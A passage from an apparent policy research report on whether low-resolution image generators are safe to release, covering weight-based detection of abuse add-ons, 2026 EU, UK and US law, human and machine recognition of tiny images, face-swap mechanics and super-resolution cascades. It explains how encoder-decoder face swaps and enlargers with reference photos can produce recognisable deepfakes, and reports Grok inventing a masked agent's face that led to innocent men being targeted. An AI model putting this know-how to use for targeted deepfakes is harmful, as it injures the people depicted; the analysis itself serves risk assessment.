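The researchers first checked that the classifier responded to what an add-on does rather than to incidental habits of the people who make such files. They trained it to separate add-ons for adult sexual content from harmless ones, then disguised the test files by altering superficial features of their weights. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a simpler classifier that read the weights directly fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

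The researchers then tested add-ons specialised for child abuse imagery, which they accessed through authorised organisations. The method identified all 18 for one base model, all 34 for another and all 74 for a third, FLUX.1-dev. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release from July 2026, describes this as 100 percent accuracy, but that figure covers only the harmful add-ons. The method also flagged 4.21% of the harmless add-ons for FLUX.1-dev. CivitAI has reported hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs in a single month. At that error rate, every 100,000 harmless files would produce about 4,200 false alarms to review.

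Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that their results do not imply near-perfect detection in practice. Their method looks for add-ons trained directly on harmful material, and it can miss a capability that arises when someone combines several add-ons or merges models. It also needs the hosting website's cooperation, so it cannot check files that people exchange privately. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) pursues the same goal. This work gives laboratories a reason to post a model on a website that screens uploads, but it does not replace a decision about the original release.

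### Legal duties in December 2026

European Union law has covered some safeguards since 2 December 2026, when the AI Act's new ban on nudification apps took effect (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Members of the European Parliament had approved the ban in June, together with measures to simplify the Act (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

The AI Act provisions quoted in Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, prohibit AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to produce such material. A provider also breaks it if the system lacks adequate safeguards and such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible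 outcome" that requires no significant technical modification. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the lower of the two applies to small and medium-sized companies.

Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. Both suit an online service better than a file of weights. The wording leaves unclear whether removing a filter from an open-weight model counts as a significant technical modification. If it does not, a filter that users can easily remove may not satisfy the law.

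The AI Act also requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. According to Jarovsky, a grace period for systems on the EU market before 2 August 2026 ended on 2 December. Providers must make the marking as robust as is technically feasible, which gives them some allowance for the limits of small pictures. Fines for breaking this rule can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover.

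The Act's research exemption is narrower than many authors may assume. It covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A laboratory that runs a generator only for its own experiments can rely on it more easily than one that posts the weights publicly for any use. Free and open-source systems have a separate exemption, but the bans and the marking duty still apply to them. Whether those rules apply to a bare file of weights is open to argument, because the Act distinguishes a model from a system, which has further components such as a user interface.

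The Crime and Policing Bill, which the UK government put before Parliament in 2025, includes an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence does not cover a general model merely because someone could misuse it.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people, including computer-generated forgeries, without their consent. It also gave online platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Releasing an image generator does not by itself make a laboratory subject to either rule.

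None of these laws sets a threshold in pixels. Resolution can matter only indirectly, through words such as "realistic" and "identifiable" in the EU ban. Under the American definition, a forgery is an image that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture. Real photographs also look coarse when shrunk, so a lack of detail alone does not exclude a small forgery from that definition.

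### What the safeguards would do for a ten-class, 32×32 model

A laboratory with a generator trained on CIFAR-10 could adopt any of the seven safeguards, but most would have little to restrict. A licence would take almost no effort to add, and the NeurIPS Code of Ethics calls for one, but there is little for a licence to forbid or an output filter to block when the generator produces images of animals and vehicles. The laboratory could remove the few training images in which a person appears beside a horse or a car, but users already cannot request images of people.

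A 32×32 colour image has only 3,072 values in which to embed a watermark, and enlarging the image might damage the mark. Watermarking still has the clearest connection to a legal duty of any of the safeguards, because the EU marking rule, where it applies, makes no exception for small pictures of harmless objects. A detector would be easy to train and might help other researchers, but it would protect against misuse only if someone wanted to pass off a 32×32 picture of, for example, a truck as real. Gaussian probing could not be used straight away, because its classifier must be trained on known harmful add-ons for the same base model.

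Gating access to the weights or withholding them would achieve little against people who could train their own model. Creţu and colleagues argue that a good defence for an open-weight model should make adapting it for misuse about as hard as training a model from scratch. That would be a formidable barrier for a large text-conditioned model, but training a CIFAR-10 model from scratch takes only about three days on one graphics card.

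These conclusions depend on the fixed list of classes and the low cost of retraining at least as much as on image size. They would not apply to a 64×64 model that accepted text prompts and was trained on photographs of people. Its developers would have a reason to filter the training data and would need to consider whether its images could show an identifiable person.

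## What people and machines can recognise in a small image

Psychologists were measuring how much detail people need to recognise a picture long before image generators existed. Their results bear on the first premise of the low-resolution argument, that the output is too coarse to deceive anyone. A picture deceives viewers only if they recognise what it shows and believe it is genuine. These experiments tested only recognition, so they can show that a small picture holds enough information to deceive, but not that people would believe it.

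### Scenes and objects at 32×32

In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman (2008) tested how far they could shrink internet photographs before people could no longer recognise the content. They asked six people to sort 585 colour photographs into 15 kinds of scene, such as bedroom, forest, street and office. Each photograph appeared at one of five resolutions between 8×8 and 256×256 pixels. The researchers smoothed the small images when enlarging them on the screen, because visible square blocks make recognition harder.

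People shown 32×32 colour images chose the right scene more than 80% of the time, only 7% below their performance at 256×256, which has 64 times as many pixels. Performance fell rapidly below 32×32. Six other people sorted greyscale versions and needed about 64×64 pixels to do as well. A 32×32 colour image holds 3,072 numbers and a 64×64 greyscale one holds 4,096, so the two groups needed roughly the same amount of information.

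In another test, four people looked at photographs reduced to 32 pixels on the shorter side and decided whether each contained a car. They missed about 10% of the cars but did much better than the best computer programs from a 2006 competition, even though the programs used the full-size photographs.

People also outlined the objects in 32×32 pictures and named more than 80% of them correctly. Some of the smallest objects were unrecognisable when the researchers cut them out and showed them alone. For example, a few dark pixels pass for a computer monitor because they sit on a desk in an office. Viewers therefore supply much of the detail themselves, so a generator that gets the layout of a scene right may not have to draw each object well.

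### Familiar faces

People need even fewer pixels to recognise a familiar face than to recognise a scene. *Face Recognition by Humans* (Sinha, Balas and colleagues, 2006) reports that people recognised more than half of a set of familiar faces at the equivalent of 7×10 pixels. Performance reached its ceiling at 19×27, or 513 pixels, about half as many as in a CIFAR-10 image.

The 7×10 figure comes from *Role of Color in Face Recognition* (Yip and Sinha, 2001). Yip and Sinha showed 37 people the faces of 24 celebrities, cut out from their backgrounds and blurred to four degrees, starting with the blurriest. Participants had no list of names to choose from, so guesses would rarely have been right. Half saw colour pictures and half saw greyscale ones. Colour made no significant difference when the faces were sharp, but it helped at the two strongest levels of blur. Ten more people did just as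 well with faces in unnatural colours, which suggests that colour helps viewers see where the hair ends and the forehead begins, and that exact skin shade matters less.

Yip and Sinha measured blur in cycles between the eyes, where one cycle is one alternation of light and dark. A cycle takes at least two pixels to draw, so their blurriest faces, at 1.5 cycles, had about as much detail as a picture with three pixels between the eyes.

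In *Relative Contributions of Internal and External Features to Face Recognition*, Jarudi and Sinha (2003) used a similar procedure with 30 people. They counted only the celebrities that each participant could name from a sharp photograph. At 3 cycles, or about six pixels, between the eyes, participants recognised more than 80% of these celebrities. Earlier experiments had produced similar results, but their participants had been told which few people they might see, which made the task easier than recognising someone in ordinary life.

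Jarudi and Sinha also tested the inner features (eyes, nose and mouth) separately from the hair and jaw-line. At 2 cycles or fewer, nobody recognised anyone from the inner features alone. The hair and jaw-line worked better in very blurry pictures, although viewers never identified more than 40% of the faces from them at any resolution. This is an obstacle for a very small deepfake that replaces someone's inner features but keeps their hair, because viewers may go by the hair. But the inner features became more useful than the hair and jaw-line at about 3.5 cycles, or seven pixels between the eyes, and a face that fills a 64×64 picture has more than that.

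People can recognise faces this blurred only if they already know them. Sinha and colleagues cite studies in which people were poor at matching two photographs of a stranger, and were much better at recognising colleagues in low-quality surveillance video than at recognising people they had rarely met. Even police officers with forensic experience did badly unless they knew the person. A coarse fake would therefore be most recognisable to the people whose opinion the victim has most reason to care about, such as friends, colleagues and classmates, or the public if the victim is famous.

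### How early face-swapping worked

The programs that made the first deepfakes generated faces at about the size of the pictures in the low-resolution datasets. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Celeb-DF*, describe the basic method, which several free programs shared. Suppose that someone wants to put Anna's face on Ben's body in a video of Ben. The program needs many pictures of both people. It trains one encoder, a network that reduces a picture of a face to a short code, and two decoders, which turn a code back into a face. Anna's pictures go through the shared encoder E and then her decoder D_A, and Ben's go through E and his decoder D_B. Training minimises the difference between each picture x and its reconstruction:

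|x − D_A(E(x))| for Anna's pictures, and |x − D_B(E(x))| for Ben's.

Because both people share one encoder, its code comes to represent what their faces have in common, such as expression. Each decoder learns one person's appearance. To make the swap, the program finds Ben's face in a frame, turns it to a standard position, crops it and computes D_A(E(x)), which gives Anna's face with Ben's expression. It then warps the new face to fit the position of Ben's head, trims it with a mask and blends its edge into the original frame. It repeats these steps for every frame with little help from the user.

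Li and colleagues give the usual size of a generated face as 64×64 or 128×128 pixels. For *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) used faceswap, one of the best-known free programs, at its default of 64 pixels. The program's encoder reduced each face to a 4×4 grid of features before the decoder rebuilt it.

The finished video is much larger than 64×64 pixels. A standing adult's head is about an eighth of their height, so the number of pixels in a face depends on the video's resolution and how close the shot is. The table gives approximate face heights in three common video formats for a person who fills the frame from top to bottom. The figure in brackets is how many times the program would have to enlarge a 64-pixel face.

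| Height of frame | Whole body | Waist up | Head and shoulders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 pixels | 60 (0.9) | 120 (1.9) | 240 (3.8) |
| 720 pixels | 90 (1.4) | 180 (2.8) | 360 (5.6) |
| 1080 pixels | 135 (2.1) | 270 (4.2) | 540 (8.4) |

In a full-length shot at 480 pixels, the generated face is already large enough to use without stretching. At 1280×720, a 90×90-pixel face covers 8,100 of the frame's 921,600 pixels, less than 1%. The rest of the frame, including the body, the room and the lighting, is real footage. A close-up is much harder because the program has to stretch the face to at least five times its size, which makes it look soft beside sharp hair and clothing.

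Simple edits can improve low-resolution images even without the enlargement programs described in the next section. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020), which describes a collection of face swaps made mostly for training detectors, reports that a sharpening filter greatly improved how the blended faces looked, with almost no extra computation. Some of the dataset's face-swapping models generated faces at 128×128 and 256×256 pixels.

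### Face-recognition systems and 64×64 swaps

The first premise also covers automatic systems. In *DeepFakes*, Korshunov and Marcel (2018) tested whether face-recognition software would accept swapped faces, and whether the size of the faces mattered. They chose 16 pairs of similar-looking people from a public set of videos in which volunteers face the camera and recite short phrases. For each pair, they trained one model to generate 64×64 faces and another to generate 128×128 faces. In total, they made 320 videos with each face size.

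Korshunov and Marcel tested two neural networks, VGG and Facenet, which turn a face into a list of numbers and compare it with the lists for people they have on file. They enrolled each of the 32 people with two genuine videos and used the other eight videos of each person to set a threshold for accepting a match. At this threshold, a system wrongly accepted people at the same rate as it wrongly rejected them. That rate, called the equal error rate, was 0.03% for VGG and 0.00% for Facenet, so both systems could tell these people apart almost perfectly. The researchers then presented the swapped videos without changing the threshold.

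| System | 64×64 swaps accepted | 128×128 swaps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 88.75% | 85.62% |
| Facenet | 94.38% | 95.00% |

The face recognition system VGG accepted 284 of 320 face-swap videos with the smaller generated face and 274 of 320 with the larger one. Facenet, another face recognition system, accepted 302 and 304. Doubling the width of the generated face made almost no difference, and VGG was slightly easier to fool with the smaller face. *Vulnerability of Face Recognition to Deep Morphing* (Korshunov and Marcel, 2019) repeats all four figures.

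Resolution was not the only difference between the models. The larger ones trained on twice as many frames for twice as many steps, and the researchers used a different method to blend their faces into the video. The volunteers sat in good light, looked at the camera, and were paired with people they already resembled. In the 2019 paper, the researchers describe the generated face as a blend of both people, so a match does not prove that the swap had removed every trace of the original person. Both recognition networks are now old, but they were among the best available at the time, so the result is enough to refute the claim that a 64×64 face is too coarse for a machine to take for a real person.

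### Whether viewers believe a coarse fake

Li and colleagues give the best reason to doubt that these early swaps deceived many people. They examined several collections of deepfakes from 2018 and 2019 and found blurry faces, visible edges, mismatched skin colours and pieces of the original face. They thought such videos could hardly convince anyone and were unlikely to have much effect. They also listed low resolution as a flaw, which they corrected in their own collection by raising the generated faces to 256×256 pixels.

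Li and colleagues changed several other things at the same time, however, including the colour matching, the mask and the flicker between frames. They scored each collection from 0 to 1 by comparing the head in the fake frames with the head in the original ones. Their new collection scored 0.92, while Korshunov and Marcel's 64×64 and 128×128 videos both scored 0.80. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the score is a rough guide to realism. Still, there is no sign in the scores that the extra pixels alone made the earlier fakes more convincing, and better blending may have mattered more.

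Korshunov and Marcel did not show their videos to people, but recommended that someone do so. Rössler and colleagues ran a related test with 143 participants, most of them computer science students. Each participant saw 60 still frames, about half of them fake, for two, four or six seconds each, and judged whether each was real. They were right 72% of the time with uncompressed frames, 71% with lightly compressed ones and 61% with heavily compressed ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Compression removes fine detail without reducing the number of pixels, so it is only a stand-in for low resolution. Two of the three methods used to make the fakes also relied on computer graphics instead of a 64-pixel network. Still, losing detail made the fakes harder to tell from real frames because it hid their mistakes.

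People do little better when they have plenty of detail to examine. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, asked 280 people to distinguish real photographs from faces generated by StyleGAN2. Participants were right 62% of the time, and for one image in every five, most of them were wrong. They were just as confident when they were wrong. Three forms of help in spotting the fakes made no significant difference.

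The same is true of recent video generators. BusinessGhana's *The number one sign you're watching an AI video*, which reprints a BBC article from October 2025, warns that blurry, pixelated clips are the most likely to fool people, because low quality hides the small inconsistencies that the best generators still produced. Matthew Stamm, who runs a media security laboratory at Drexel University, adds that poor quality does not prove a video is fake. Plenty of genuine footage is poor because it comes from security cameras or old phones, or has been forwarded many times. People expect a portrait to be sharp, so a coarse one looks suspicious, but the same quality looks normal in a clip presented as car park camera footage.

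### Whether detectors can catch small images

Detectors might identify small fakes even if people struggle to. Aczel and colleagues at ETH Zürich tested this with the diffusion models they had trained on 19 datasets at 32×32 pixels. For each dataset they trained six detectors on equal numbers of real and generated images, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Two were small networks with about 40,000 weights each, and two were larger, with about 520,000 each. One network of each size took the pixels as input, and the other took the image's spatial frequencies, which show how much fine and coarse pattern it contains. The remaining two detectors used ResNet-18, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet. The researchers trained only the last layer of one and fine-tuned all of the other.

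The results vary a good deal with the detector and the kind of picture. The table gives the accuracy at 32×32 for CIFAR-10, the photographs of facial expressions in FER-2013, and CT scans of organs.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Facial expressions | CT scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, pixels | 57.7% | 77.8% | 72.1% |
| Larger network, pixels | 97.7% | 93.8% | 87.4% |
| Small network, frequencies | 98.5% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
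| Larger network, frequencies | 99.1% | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| ResNet, last layer only | 81.5% | 84.4% | 74.1% |
| ResNet, fully fine-tuned | 99.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the smallest pixel detector did little better than chance, while a network of the same size that examined frequencies was almost always right. The generated images therefore contained clear traces of their origin that the pixel detector missed. On the facial-expression images, only the fine-tuned ResNet came close to perfect accuracy.

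Aczel and colleagues also trained generators on the CT scans at 32×32, 64×64 and 128×128. Most detectors did comparatively badly at 32×32, though the fine-tuned ResNet was already strong at that size. Most did slightly better at 64×64, and all were very accurate at 128×128.

Some of this follows from the mathematics of detection. If p(x) is the probability of a picture x among real images and q(x) its probability among generated ones, and the two kinds are equally common, then the best accuracy that any detector can reach is

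½ ∫ max(p(x), q(x)) dx = ½ + ¼ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx.

Aczel and colleagues prove that when the generator matches the real pictures perfectly, the last integral is zero and no detector can do better than guessing. Shrinking real and generated pictures in the same way can remove evidence that a detector could use, but it can't increase that integral, because it only merges pictures that differed in their details.

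The larger fake CT scans were easier to detect partly because they were worse imitations. The team used the same generator design at every size, and its FID rose with resolution. Large scans from a generator designed for large images might be harder to detect. CT scans are also greyscale and look much alike, so the effect may be larger or smaller for photographs of people.

The high scores also warrant some caution. The team trained each detector on pictures from the same generator it was tested on, whereas a newspaper or platform usually does not know which generator made a picture. The team used only one type of generator, with an FID of 17.45 on CIFAR-10, while Karras and colleagues had reached 1.79 three years earlier. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since even two sets of real CIFAR-10 pictures scored 3.23 against each other in the ETH Zürich study, but a better generator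 would leave fewer traces. No human judges took part, so the study does not show whether people would have accepted the pictures.

Korshunov and Marcel found the opposite effect of size in their videos, where the lower-resolution fakes were easier to detect. Their best detector used 129 measures of image quality, including blurriness, and had an equal error rate of 3.33% on the 64×64 swaps and 8.97% on the 128×128 ones. The likely reason is that a stretched 64-pixel face is blurrier than a real one filmed by the same camera, whereas the ETH Zürich detectors compared small generated pictures with equally small real ones. Li and colleagues describe another detector, designed to find the distortions left by resizing the face to fit the frame. Shrinking or heavily compressing the whole video would probably hide some of this evidence.

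### Which harms need fine detail

Fine detail matters most when people will examine a picture closely or when the deception depends on something small. A portrait that fills a screen, a close-up in high-definition video and a photograph of a document with readable print all need far more than 64×64 pixels. So does fooling an iris scanner, which relies on details that a low-resolution face does not contain. For these harms, the first premise holds as long as nobody enlarges the output.

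Someone who puts a classmate's face into a sexual video only needs viewers to recognise the victim, and a few dozen pixels across the face are enough for people who know them. The maker of a political fake also needs viewers to believe it, but can present it as poor footage shot from a distance. Face swaps at 64×64 could also deceive older face-recognition software, at least under the favourable conditions of Korshunov and Marcel's tests.

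A 64×64 output size therefore does not guarantee safety, although not every model with that output size can do these things. The face-swapping programs worked because they had learned a particular person's face and had a real video to place it in. A model that generates invented faces at the same size can produce a stranger's face for a small profile picture, but its user cannot target a particular person. People would recognise the 32×32 trucks from a CIFAR-10 generator, and those pictures are harmless because of their subject rather than their resolution.

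## Enlarging a small generated image

The second premise of the low-resolution argument is that nobody can enlarge a small picture into something harmful. Plain stretching leaves a 64-pixel face blurry in a close-up. Super-resolution programs, or enlargers, avoid the blur by filling in plausible detail as they enlarge the image. Since about 2021, they have been good enough to turn a 64×64 generator into the first stage of a high-resolution one.

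### Why an enlarger has to invent detail

If each pixel in a small image is the average of a square block of pixels in a large one, different large images can produce the same small one. For example, four grey pixels that average 100 could all be 100, or two could be 60 and two 140. When a 64×64 image is enlarged to 1024×1024, each pixel becomes a block of 256. The small image fixes only the average of each block in each colour, so the enlarger has to supply 255 of every 256 values. In total, it receives 12,288 numbers and returns 3,145,728.

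Most ways of filling the blocks look like static, and an enlarger learns from photographs which ones look real. Many candidates still remain. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) points out that the number of large images that shrink to the same small one grows exponentially with the enlargement factor. *Hallucination Score* (2025), which proposes a measure of false detail in enlarged pictures, accepts that restoring everything is infeasible for the same reason.

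Many earlier enlargers dealt with this badly. Their training penalised the squared difference between the output and the original photograph, and the output that keeps this penalty lowest is the average of all the candidates, weighted by how likely each one is:

best guess = ∫ large × p(large | small) d(large)

The probability of a particular large picture, given the small one, is written p(large | small). Earlier enlargers that output an average of the possible large pictures produced blur, because averaging many sharp faces whose eyes differ slightly gives a face with smeared eyes. Many newer enlargers draw a single picture at random according to p(large | small), so likelier pictures come up more often. The result is sharp and plausible, but nothing in the small picture can confirm that it is the true one.

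Saharia, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Image Super-Resolution via Iterative Refinement*, enlarged small images with a diffusion model called SR3. They stretched the small image to the target size by ordinary interpolation and gave it to the network together with a large image of pure noise. The network then removed the noise step by step, using the stretched image as a guide, and different noise led to different detail. In one test, the researchers enlarged faces from 16×16 to 128×128 pixels, showed people the small face with the real photograph and the enlarged version, and asked them to pick the photograph. People chose SR3's version close to 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. They chose the versions made by the GAN-based enlargers in the comparison at most 34% of the time.

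### How a cascade works

A cascade is a generator that draws a small image first and then enlarges it with one or more super-resolution models. With a single enlarger, the probability that it produces a particular large picture is

p(large) = ∫ p(large | small) p(small) d(small)

The probability that the first model draws a particular small picture is p(small), and the probability that the enlarger turns that picture into the large one is p(large | small). The integral adds up the product of the two over every small picture that could have produced the large one. A cascade can be used without calculating the integral. The program draws a small picture from the first model, then uses the enlarger to draw a large one from it.

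Because the two terms are separate, different people can train the two models at different times. Ho, Saharia and colleagues (2021), in *Cascaded Diffusion Models for High Fidelity Image Generation*, list this as an advantage of the design. They also found that low resolutions matter most for final image quality, so a cascade can devote most of its capacity to the early stages, which need less compute. This finding counts against dismissing a 64×64 model as a toy version of a large one.

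In a cascade, each enlarger is trained on shrunken real photographs but used on generated pictures, which have flaws that no shrunken photograph has. It may add detail to a flaw as if it were part of the scene, and a second enlarger may then add more. Ho and colleagues reduced this problem by degrading the small pictures during training. Random noise worked best for enlargers with small outputs, and blur worked best for those with outputs of 128×128 and 256×256. An enlarger trained this way learns to keep the broad layout of its input and replace the rest. Their cascade for ImageNet, with a separate model at each size, beat BigGAN-deep, an established GAN, at 256×256.

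Saharia, Ho and colleagues added two SR3 enlargers to a model that generated invented faces at 64×64, and the three stages together produced faces at 1024×1024. Releasing only the first stage of such a system does not prevent others from adding the remaining two.

### Imagen step by step

Google's Imagen, which the company did not release, generates a small image from a text prompt and then enlarges it twice. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes how T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text, first converts the prompt into lists of numbers. Guided by those numbers, a diffusion model with 2 billion weights generates a 64×64 image. A second diffusion model, with 600 million weights, enlarges the image to 256×256, and a third, with 400 million, enlarges it to 1024×1024. The model with the smallest output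 therefore has two-thirds of the diffusion weights.

Both enlargers receive the prompt as well as the picture. The second learned from 256×256 pieces cut from 1024×1024 images, each paired with a 64×64 version of the same piece. It works on complete pictures only when someone uses the system.

The Imagen team also added noise to the small pictures when training its enlargers. It chose the noise level at random for each training example and gave the enlarger that level as an input. When generating, the team could set the level, and for its best pictures it usually chose between 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Enlargers trained without noise generally scored worse on both realism and agreement with the prompt.

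To measure realism, the team gave Imagen 200 captions from a public collection of photographs. Imagen generated each picture at 64×64 pixels and enlarged it to 256×256, and people then compared it with the original photograph. They judged Imagen's picture more photorealistic 39.5% of the time, or 43.9% when captions mentioning people were excluded. A rate of 50% would mean they could not tell the difference.

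Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, later found evidence about which stage decides what a picture shows while using Imagen to recognise objects. They added noise to a photograph, used the model to remove it with a different label as the prompt each time, and chose the label that gave the most accurate reconstruction. The 64×64 model did this well, but the enlargers did poorly because they followed the small picture so closely that they largely ignored the prompt. Changing the enlargers' prompt produced pictures "imperceptibly different to the human eye".

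This was an explanatory remark in a paper about classification, and the Imagen team's supplement qualifies it. Saharia, Chan and colleagues turned the same 64×64 picture into a photograph, an oil painting or an illustration by raising the noise level to 0.3 and making the enlargers follow the prompt more strongly. The enlargers could change the style, but the subject and composition still came from the first stage. If a user asks a system like this for a compromising picture of a politician, the 64×64 model draws both the politician and the compromising situation.

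### Cascades that people can download

DeepFloyd IF, from a Stability AI laboratory, closely follows Imagen's design. The European Open Source AI Index dates the model's release to April 2023 and lists its first-stage weights as a gated download. The parameter counts below come from the Imagen paper and DeepFloyd's user instructions.

| Stage | Imagen | DeepFloyd IF |
|---|---|---|
| Text to 64×64 | 2 billion | 4.3 billion |
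| 64×64 to 256×256 | 600 million | 1.2 billion |
| 256×256 to 1024×1024 | 400 million | Stable x4, a separate enlarger |

DeepFloyd reports an FID of 6.66 on the same collection of photographs for which Imagen scored 7.27, so the open version was at least as good by that measure. All three stages fit on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The last row of the table is the most relevant to the second premise, because it shows that DeepFloyd's users reach full size with an enlarger that is not part of the IF model. This suggests that a laboratory can't rely on withholding its own enlarger to keep its 64×64 pictures small. The filtered version of GLIDE is another public model with a 64×64 first stage.

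People with enough computing power can also extend the small model itself. In *Matryoshka Diffusion Models* (2023), Gu, Zhai and colleagues at Apple trained a network at 64×64, added layers around it for larger sizes, and continued training the whole network at several resolutions together. The largest versions generated 1024×1024 images from text after training on only 12 million images. Networks that started at 64×64 learned to generate 256×256 images much faster than those trained at full size from the beginning.

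In the Apple team's own comparison, this method clearly outperformed a cascade built on the same 64×64 model. It scored worse than the earlier cascade by Ho and colleagues, which had an FID of 4.88 on ImageNet at 256×256, while Apple's best was 6.62. Extending a model is also much harder than attaching a finished enlarger. The Apple team designed its small network for the purpose and trained the text-to-image versions on 32 data-centre graphics cards, often for two to five days. An arbitrary 64×64 model downloaded from elsewhere may not work with this method.

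### Enlargers and resolution-free generators in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since begun to merge the two stages. *Everything at Every Scale* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a diffusion model called SKILD, which during training removes fine detail from pictures first and broad shapes last. Reversing this process from pure noise generates a new picture, while starting from a point where the broad shapes still survive enlarges an existing one. A single trained model enlarged ImageNet pictures by any factor from two to eight, with no separate enlarger.

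Chen and colleagues compared SKILD with ten other entries at enlarging pictures from 64×64 to 256×256. SKILD scored best on three measures meant to reflect human perception, although eight of the ten were closer to the original photographs pixel by pixel. Averaging over possible pictures gives a blurry result that is closer to the original by pixel measures but looks worse than a single sampled picture. They warn that enlargers can produce plausible but incorrect detail, which could mislead forensic or medical users. The test also favored SKILD, because it started from pictures that its own process had blurred and added noise to. The team has not yet extended it to pictures damaged by real cameras and compression.

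Enlargers have also become faster. *Causal Diffusion for Extreme Super-Resolution in Interactive Games* (2026) presents one that enlarges video-game frames from 120 to 960 pixels in height, which gives each frame 64 times as many pixels. It takes about 0.075 seconds per frame, or roughly 13 frames per second, on one professional graphics card. Video is harder to enlarge than still images because surfaces would flicker if the enlarger invented new detail for every frame. The result is for game frames rather than faces, so it is little evidence of how a face swap would look after the same treatment.

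*RaPD* (Ge, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-conditioned generator with no fixed output size. It produces a continuous description of a picture instead of a grid of pixels. A second network, the renderer, can calculate the colour at any position, so the user can choose the resolution. The team trained the description on images of up to 512×512 pixels and rendered coherent pictures at 4096×4096. A picture of that size took 2.13 seconds, while two comparable generators that work on a fixed grid needed more than 61. On a test of long, detailed prompts, however, a version trained further at 1024×1024 did worse than its competitors at that size and at 2048×2048.

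RaPD was trained on images with 64 times as many pixels as a 64×64 image, so it doesn't show that a model trained at 64×64 could do the same. It does show that a generator's output size is a poor basis for a release decision, because output size is an adjustable setting in models of this kind.

Enlargement still has limits. *UltraZoom* (2025) notes that errors accumulate along a cascade, and that methods that accept any enlargement factor often give overly smooth results at extreme ones. Other methods zoom in repeatedly and generate new detail at each step, but according to *MicroZoom* (2026) they don't refer to what the real object looks like up close. Neither problem limits misuse much at the sizes that matter here, because going from 64 to 512 pixels is an eightfold enlargement, which *MicroZoom* treats as standard.

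### When the invented detail changes a face

For deepfakes, the invented detail has to keep the victim recognisable, and the PULSE program from Duke University is the best-known example of an enlarger that failed to do so. PULSE does not add detail to the small picture. It searches for a suitable face among those that StyleGAN, NVIDIA's face generator, can produce. If G(z) is the face that StyleGAN makes from a list of numbers z, PULSE looks for a z that satisfies

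‖shrink(G(z)) − small‖ ≤ ε

In words, the generated face, when shrunk, must match the input to within a small error ε. PULSE starts with a random z and adjusts it 100 times, which took about five seconds on a graphics card of the time. It could turn a 16×16 face into a 1024×1024 one, with 4,096 times as many pixels. When Menon and colleagues asked 40 people to rate 128×128 faces on a scale from 1 to 5, real photographs averaged 3.74 and PULSE's faces 3.60. Starting from a different z produced a visibly different face that also matched the input when shrunk.

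Duke Today's *Artificial intelligence makes blurry faces look more than 60 times sharper* (2020) said that the sharpened portraits "might differ subtly from the real person", but larger differences soon emerged. VICE's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem* recounts that someone put a pixelated picture of Obama into an online tool based on PULSE and got back a white man. Pictures of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Lucy Liu became white women. PULSE's makers replied that it produces faces of imaginary people and does not recover the original.

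Menon and colleagues also looked for the cause. PULSE found matching faces for 79.2% of Black people in a test set, the lowest rate of any group, but the second-lowest rate was for white people, at 83.4%, so failed matches could not be the main reason. They attributed the results mostly to StyleGAN, citing an analysis in which 72.6% of the faces it generated were white and 10.1% were Black. The artist Mario Klingemann blamed the search method instead. He got more varied faces from the same picture of Obama and the same StyleGAN model by starting the search from different points, though Menon and colleagues had tried new starting points and seen no effect. Klingemann estimated in a Verge article, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that millions of faces probably reduce to the same pattern of pixels, all equally correct.

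People immediately recognized Obama in the pixelated picture, but the sharp version PULSE produced no longer looked like him. Enlarging can therefore ruin a deepfake that would have worked at its original size, and anyone who wants a sharp image that still looks like the person needs a better method than PULSE.

Invented detail can also harm people whom nobody set out to depict. In January 2026, after an immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis, X users asked the chatbot Grok to "unmask" the agent, who was masked in videos of the event. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that the resulting face circulated with a name of unclear origin, and that at least two men with that name, neither connected to the shooting, faced an outpouring of anger. Hany Farid, who analyses digital images at the University of California, Berkeley,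 told NPR that AI enhancement tends to invent facial details, so a clear picture may be worthless for identifying anyone. The missing information here was hidden by a mask rather than lost to a shortage of pixels, but the program filled it in the same way, by inventing details.

Reference photographs of the same person greatly reduce this problem when they are available. *TimeWeaver* (2026) notes that without them a restored face may drift from the person's real identity, especially if the input is badly damaged. *IConFace* (Niu, Zhang and Qing, 2026) accepts up to three references. The damaged picture guides the structure of the result, and the references supply lasting personal traits that the damage has erased. *MeInTime* (2026) accepts any number of references, including ones that show the person at a different age. Even with references, the output is partly a guess. Niu and colleagues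 found that preserving someone's identity does not guarantee an exact match to the original picture.

These methods weaken the second premise when the small picture shows a particular person. The people most exposed to deepfakes, from politicians to classmates with social media accounts, usually have photographs online, and the likeness in the enlarged image comes largely from those photographs.

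### What an enlarger cannot add

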